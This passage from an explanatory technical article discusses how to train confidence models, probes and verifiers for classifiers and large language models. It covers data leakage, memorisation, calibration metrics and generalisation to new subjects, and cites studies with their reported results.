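Varying the share of right answers can even make the confidence model underconfident. The ResNet-18 was right on 97.2% of its training images. In odd-numbered updates, it would be right on half the images in the virtual testing sets, on average, while in all other batches it would be wrong on roughly the ordinary 2.8%. If every batch counted equally, about 15% of the marks would be "wrong", compared with about 8% on new images.

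An engineer could give the loop the missing information by drawing the virtual testing sets from a small held-out set. The trial step would use the plentiful training images, and the second step would check whether what the confidence model learned also applies to images the classifier hasn't seen. The held-out errors would still influence the confidence model's weights, so it could memorise a few hundred of them over many updates. The engineer would therefore need other held-out images to decide when to stop training.

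## How does the choice arise for large language models?

A large language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vast collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, or reward it for good answers. "Training data" can mean the data from either stage, so an engineer who wants to train the confidence model on realistic errors has to consider both.

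*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) points out that the pretraining data of general-purpose models are extremely large and usually not public. An engineer therefore can't collect marks from them, as was done for ConfidNet with CIFAR-10's training set, and can't be sure that a given question isn't in them. Whoever fine-tunes a model, however, knows which questions it was fine-tuned on and how many times it went through them.

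Carrell and colleagues found with images that an example used only once is nearly as good as a new one, so the number of passes matters. Pretraining may involve only one pass, but a popular question can appear on many web pages, so the model may still train on it many times.

Most recent studies of confidence start with a language model that is already trained. The researchers run it on the training questions of a public dataset, mark its answers and train a confidence model on the marks. They haven't fine-tuned the language model on those questions, so the dataset's "training set" is a training set only for the confidence model, and they don't need to split the questions between the two models. An engineer who fine-tunes the language model on the same questions does face the choice.

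### Questions that may be in the pretraining data

Suppose 30% of the questions in a public dataset leaked into a language model's pretraining data. The model answers 95% of those correctly and 60% of the rest, so its overall accuracy on the dataset is 70.5%. On users' new questions, none of which leaked, its accuracy is only 60%. A confidence model trained on the dataset would therefore put the odds that an answer to a new question is right about 1.6 times too high. Holding out part of the dataset wouldn't reveal this, because about 30% of the held-out questions would have leaked too.

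*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) uses two datasets, one of which dates from 2015 and is almost certainly in the training data of leading models. The models got only 65% to 77% of its questions right, so they hadn't memorised all the answers, but the researchers think the exposure probably inflated their confidence.

Researchers deal with possible leaks in several ways:

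- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) keeps its 200 questions private, which also prevents outsiders from checking them.
- *MMBench-Live* (2026) compares a model's confidence on original questions and on paraphrases, since memorisation may raise it only for the original wording. The test mostly detects memorised text and can't identify leaked images.
- *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) searched models' written reasoning for signs that they had memorised the life-expectancy statistics behind some questions. The main results held on the 4,188 of 8,261 responses that showed no such signs.

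New questions are the simplest safeguard. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a language model starts answering, whether it will succeed. For one model, the probe for problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, scored 0.867 on old validation problems and 0.679 on new test problems. For two other models, the scores fell from 0.753 to 0.701 and from 0.761 to 0.286. Leaks of the old problems into the models' training data could cause such drops. But the test had only 30 problems, and the researchers had picked each probe's layer and token position by its validation score, so chance could also explain much of the difference.

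Questions about events after the pretraining cutoff are certainly new to the language model, but it gets them wrong because its training data lacked the facts. A confidence model could therefore do well just by recognising recent events. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) guards against this by also testing its correctness probe on only the 296 questions from before the cutoff.

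### Probes on inner layers

Chen and colleagues' probes predicted an image's class, but a probe can also predict directly whether an answer is right. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, built one for a model with two billion parameters:

1. The language model answers a question, and a program grades the answer against reference answers.
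2. The researchers take the 2,304 numbers in the final layer at the answer's last token and rescale each to a common range.
3. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds a constant, and converts the sum into a probability of being right.

Training on the marks changes only the 2,305 numbers in step 3, and the language model stays frozen. More than 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension dataset. The probe was trained on the training questions and tested on 10,705 answers to validation questions, of which 81% were right. The probe's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the nearest equivalent of MCP.

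The probe was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.22 compared with 0.11 for the token probabilities. Overfitting probably wasn't the cause, because the probe was underconfident. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 76% of the right answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were right, which implies that more than half of the answers scoring below 0.5 were also right. Testing the probe on questions it hadn't seen therefore measured its calibration fairly but didn't correct it.

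A good score on held-out questions can also come from something other than the model's inner state. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten visible features of the answer text matched or beat probes when models wrote their own answers. It also found that rough automatic grading can create a false signal that survives tests on other data. For example, if a grader tends to mark long answers right, a probe can learn to detect length and still score well on held-out answers marked by the same grader.

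*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) looked at another shortcut, the difficulty of the question. Early in a model's reasoning, its inner states added little to a prediction that already accounted for difficulty, but they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

The choice of data can arise a second time inside the confidence model. Vazhentsev and colleagues first describe the inner states of good answers by their centre μ and their spread Σ. They then measure how far a new state h lies from the centre:

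distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

A linear regression predicts an answer's quality from these distances in every layer. Answers used to fit μ and Σ would tend to lie closer to the centre than new ones, so the researchers fit μ and Σ on one part of their data and the regression on the other. They then refit μ and Σ on all the data, much as an engineer retrains the final classifier after out-of-fold prediction.

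### Predicting whether a model can answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict, before proposing any answer, the probability that they could answer a question correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each training question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the language model wrote 30 answers, with some randomness so that they could differ. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". The researchers added an output for P(IK) and fine-tuned the whole network to predict these marks.

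The answers came from the pretrained model, with ten other trivia questions in the prompt to show the format. It hadn't been fine-tuned on TriviaQA, so the marks could be in-sample only through pretraining. To check for overfitting, the researchers tested P(IK) on held-out trivia questions, where it was very well calibrated. They used unusually large batches of 7,680 examples because the individual marks were noisy.

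Later methods train a model to write its confidence next to its answer. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) samples several answers to each question, measures how often they agree, and uses calibration data to convert this agreement into a target confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) found that about 2,000 training examples were enough for good results.

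### Learning confidence and answers together

Fine-tuning a language model to answer better can also change its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than the same models after pretraining alone. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned models for ten passes and tested confidence scores after each. The prediction rejection ratio, a ranking measure on which random order scores 0 and perfect order scores 1, fell by up to 0.290 from one pass to the next. Marks collected before fine-tuning may therefore describe the finished model badly.

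In reinforcement learning, a model practises on questions and receives a reward for each answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding only right answers harms calibration. Its method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence c along with its answer, and pays

reward = r − (c − r)²,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gains both from accurate confidence and from choosing answers that are more likely to be right. RLCR improved calibration on familiar and new kinds of question, and did better than separate classifiers trained afterwards to score answers.

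In this formula, p is the chance of being right on the practice questions. On the first pass, the model answers each question before learning from it, so the outcome is out-of-sample, as it is when DEUP scores new examples before training on them. After many passes, the model may get nearly all the practice questions right, and the best c for them then approaches 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* compares training methods, so it doesn't show how much this effect matters.

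*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared RLCR with another method, CARE, after recalibrating both on 500 or 1,000 examples from their training datasets. RLCR had the lower ECE on questions like those it had trained on, but on other datasets CARE's ECE was as low or lower.

A large fall in ECE can also come with only a small gain in ranking. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent, a language model that carries out tasks in steps, to state its chance of success. For the early steps, ECE fell from 0.277 to between 0.051 and 0.133, depending on the reward, while AUROC rose by only 0.05 to 0.10. Over all steps, the agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, closer to the success rate of 0.057. The researchers conclude that the agent had largely learned how rarely it succeeds.

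### Verifiers trained on the generator's own problems

A verifier scores several solutions to the same problem so that a system can return the best one. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the language model that writes the solutions, called the generator, and the verifier both learned from the same 7,500 school mathematics problems:

1. Fine-tune the generator for two passes through the problems.
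2. Have it write 100 solutions to each, and mark a solution right if its final answer is right.
3. Train the verifier on these marks for one pass.
4. On a test problem, write 100 new solutions and return the one with the highest score.

Like ConfidNet, the verifier was trained with labels from questions the judged model had trained on. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered alone.

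Cobbe and colleagues limited overfitting in both models. They stopped training the generator after two passes through the data because more passes made its solutions less varied and sharply reduced the chance that at least one of 100 solutions to a test problem was right. Stopping early probably also kept the generator's errors on training problems more like its errors on new ones, although the researchers didn't measure this. They made the verifier a separate network so that training it wouldn't make the generator overfit more.

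The verifier could also overfit, because its 750,000 training solutions covered only 7,500 problems. If the right answer to one problem is 18, the verifier can grade all 100 solutions to that problem correctly by memorising "18", which won't help with a new problem. The researchers thought this was why verifiers brought no benefit when there were few training problems. A verifier that predicted the outcome after every token worked better than one that judged only the complete solution. The second kind soon overfitted, but it did about as well as the first when the researchers randomly switched off 20% of the signals between its layers during training.

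An engineer should hold out whole problems, because a verifier that has memorised a problem's answer would also do well on held-out solutions to that problem. Near-duplicate images belong in the same fold for the same reason.

Recent verifiers also learn from public training problems. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) had a finished language model write four solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and balanced the correct and incorrect examples. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) trained its verifier on 97.5% of the same problems, with 16 solutions to each, and kept the other 2.5% for validation. MATH has been public since 2021, so the developers of a finished model may have fine-tuned it on these problems. If they did so but left out MATH's test problems, the model would be more accurate on the training problems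 than on the test problems, and comparing the two accuracies would give a warning of the fine-tuning.

### Errors made by other language models

A confidence model for one language model can learn from other language models' answers, marked right or wrong. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained one confidence model on eight language models' answers to MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. They compared it with confidence models each trained on a single language model's answers. They used 70% of the questions for training, 5% for recalibration and 25% for testing, and kept each question in the same set for every language model so that no test question appeared in training.

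The shared confidence model had an AUROC of 0.890 on Llama3.1-8B's answers, compared with 0.857 for the one trained only on answers from that model. On Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, the shared model scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for the confidence model trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. The advantage may come partly from the shared model's larger training set, which had about eight times as many answers.

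An engineer who has fine-tuned a language model on all the available questions could collect many errors from other models that haven't trained on them. These errors would show which questions are hard and which answers are doubtful, but not what the fine-tuned model itself gets wrong. Kadavath and colleagues found a small sign that the identity of the model matters. They tested two language models with different pretraining data. For one, a P(IK) model made better predictions when it was built from that same language model (an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846). For the other, it made no difference.

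### New questions and new subjects

A confidence model can fail on new questions because it has memorised its training questions. It can also fail on a new subject because the patterns it learned don't hold there. Testing it on held-out trivia questions shows whether it has memorised the trivia questions it was trained on. Training it on trivia questions the language model hasn't seen keeps the language model's own memorisation from distorting the errors the confidence model learns from. Neither shows how well the confidence model will do on arithmetic.

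Kadavath and colleagues measured both. These are the results for P(IK) on held-out questions, with the Brier score, where lower is better:

| | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
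| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The four tasks are those in the first four rows, so school mathematics was new to both versions. On arithmetic, the version trained on trivia ranked questions very well but had a poor Brier score, so recalibration could have corrected much of the error. On missing words, both its Brier score and its ranking were poor, and recalibration can't fix poor ranking. Training on four tasks helped even with school mathematics, though confidence there went from mostly too low to too high.

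Xiao and colleagues found a case where only calibration suffered. They tested the confidence model trained on MMLU on answers to TriviaQA:

| | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model whether the answer is right | 0.839 | 0.155 |
| Trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| Trained on MMLU, recalibrated on 5% of TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The 5% was only about 700 answers, but it came from the new dataset. The same number of held-out MMLU answers couldn't have shown how accurate the language models were on TriviaQA.

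Probes have had mixed results on new subjects. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), probes trained on school mathematics and on competition mathematics worked well on each other's problems. They were less well calibrated on the harder AIME problems, and probes did not transfer reliably from logic to mathematics. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on trivia questions predicted success on several other knowledge datasets but did worse on mathematical reasoning. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested methods that use a model's internal states to detect made-up statements, and none did better than chance on new kinds of data.

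### Why learned confidence stays local

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer an explanation in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained confidence models to predict the TCP of ten language models, of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Each confidence model was a copy of the original language model with a small set of extra weights and a probe at the end. They split the questions by topic, so a topic such as ophthalmology might appear only in the test set.

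On the test topics, the correlation between predicted and actual TCP averaged 0.73. Before training, when the researchers simply asked the language models for a number, it was 0.04. But on science and medicine, the predictions followed something else more closely, which the researchers call output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log M.

Here H is the entropy of the language model's probabilities for the M options, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Consistency is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when all options are equally likely. Like MCP, consistency is high when the model is confident but wrong. For one language model on medical questions, predicted TCP correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with actual TCP (0.81). The confidence model gave high scores to many questions on which the language model reliably chose the same wrong option.

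On arithmetic, where the test topic was very similar to the training topics, the same language model's figures were 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for actual TCP. The researchers also tested confidence models trained on arithmetic with science and medicine questions, and the predictions again followed consistency more closely than actual TCP. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training questions in meaning, the closer its predicted TCP was to consistency.

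So on subjects far from its training questions, the confidence model falls back on a signal much like MCP, which the engineer already has. Yax and colleagues call the better predictions near the training questions "implicit contamination", because the confidence model has learned how well the language model does on those topics. Training on realistic errors doesn't prevent this. The confidence model was trained on marks from language models that the researchers hadn't fine-tuned on the questions, and it still detected confident errors only near its training questions.

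### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compared training a confidence model on questions used to fine-tune the language model with training it on questions left out of fine-tuning. Cobbe and colleagues used only problems that the language model had been fine-tuned on. The studies of P(IK), probes and correctness models mostly judged language models that the researchers hadn't fine-tuned on the questions. Probe studies that use cross-validation, such as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, normally train several copies of the probe but don't retrain the language model. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also uses folds to set softer targets for its confidence model. Neither procedure removes the effect of the language model having memorised a question.

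Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning a language model on half of a question set, then training one confidence model on that half and another on the other half. They would train both confidence models on the same number of questions and, in a second run, on the same number of errors. They would measure AUROC and ECE on new questions from the same source and on questions from a new subject, after one pass of fine-tuning and again after ten. The choice of half should matter little after one pass and much more after ten, when the language model gets few of its fine-tuning questions wrong.

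An out-of-fold version would work well for verifiers. Five generators could each train on 6,000 of Cobbe and colleagues' 7,500 problems and write solutions to the other 1,500. The total number of solutions would stay the same, so the main extra computation would be five short fine-tuning runs. Because the verifier takes text as input, it would avoid the mismatch between internal features that ConfidNet would face.
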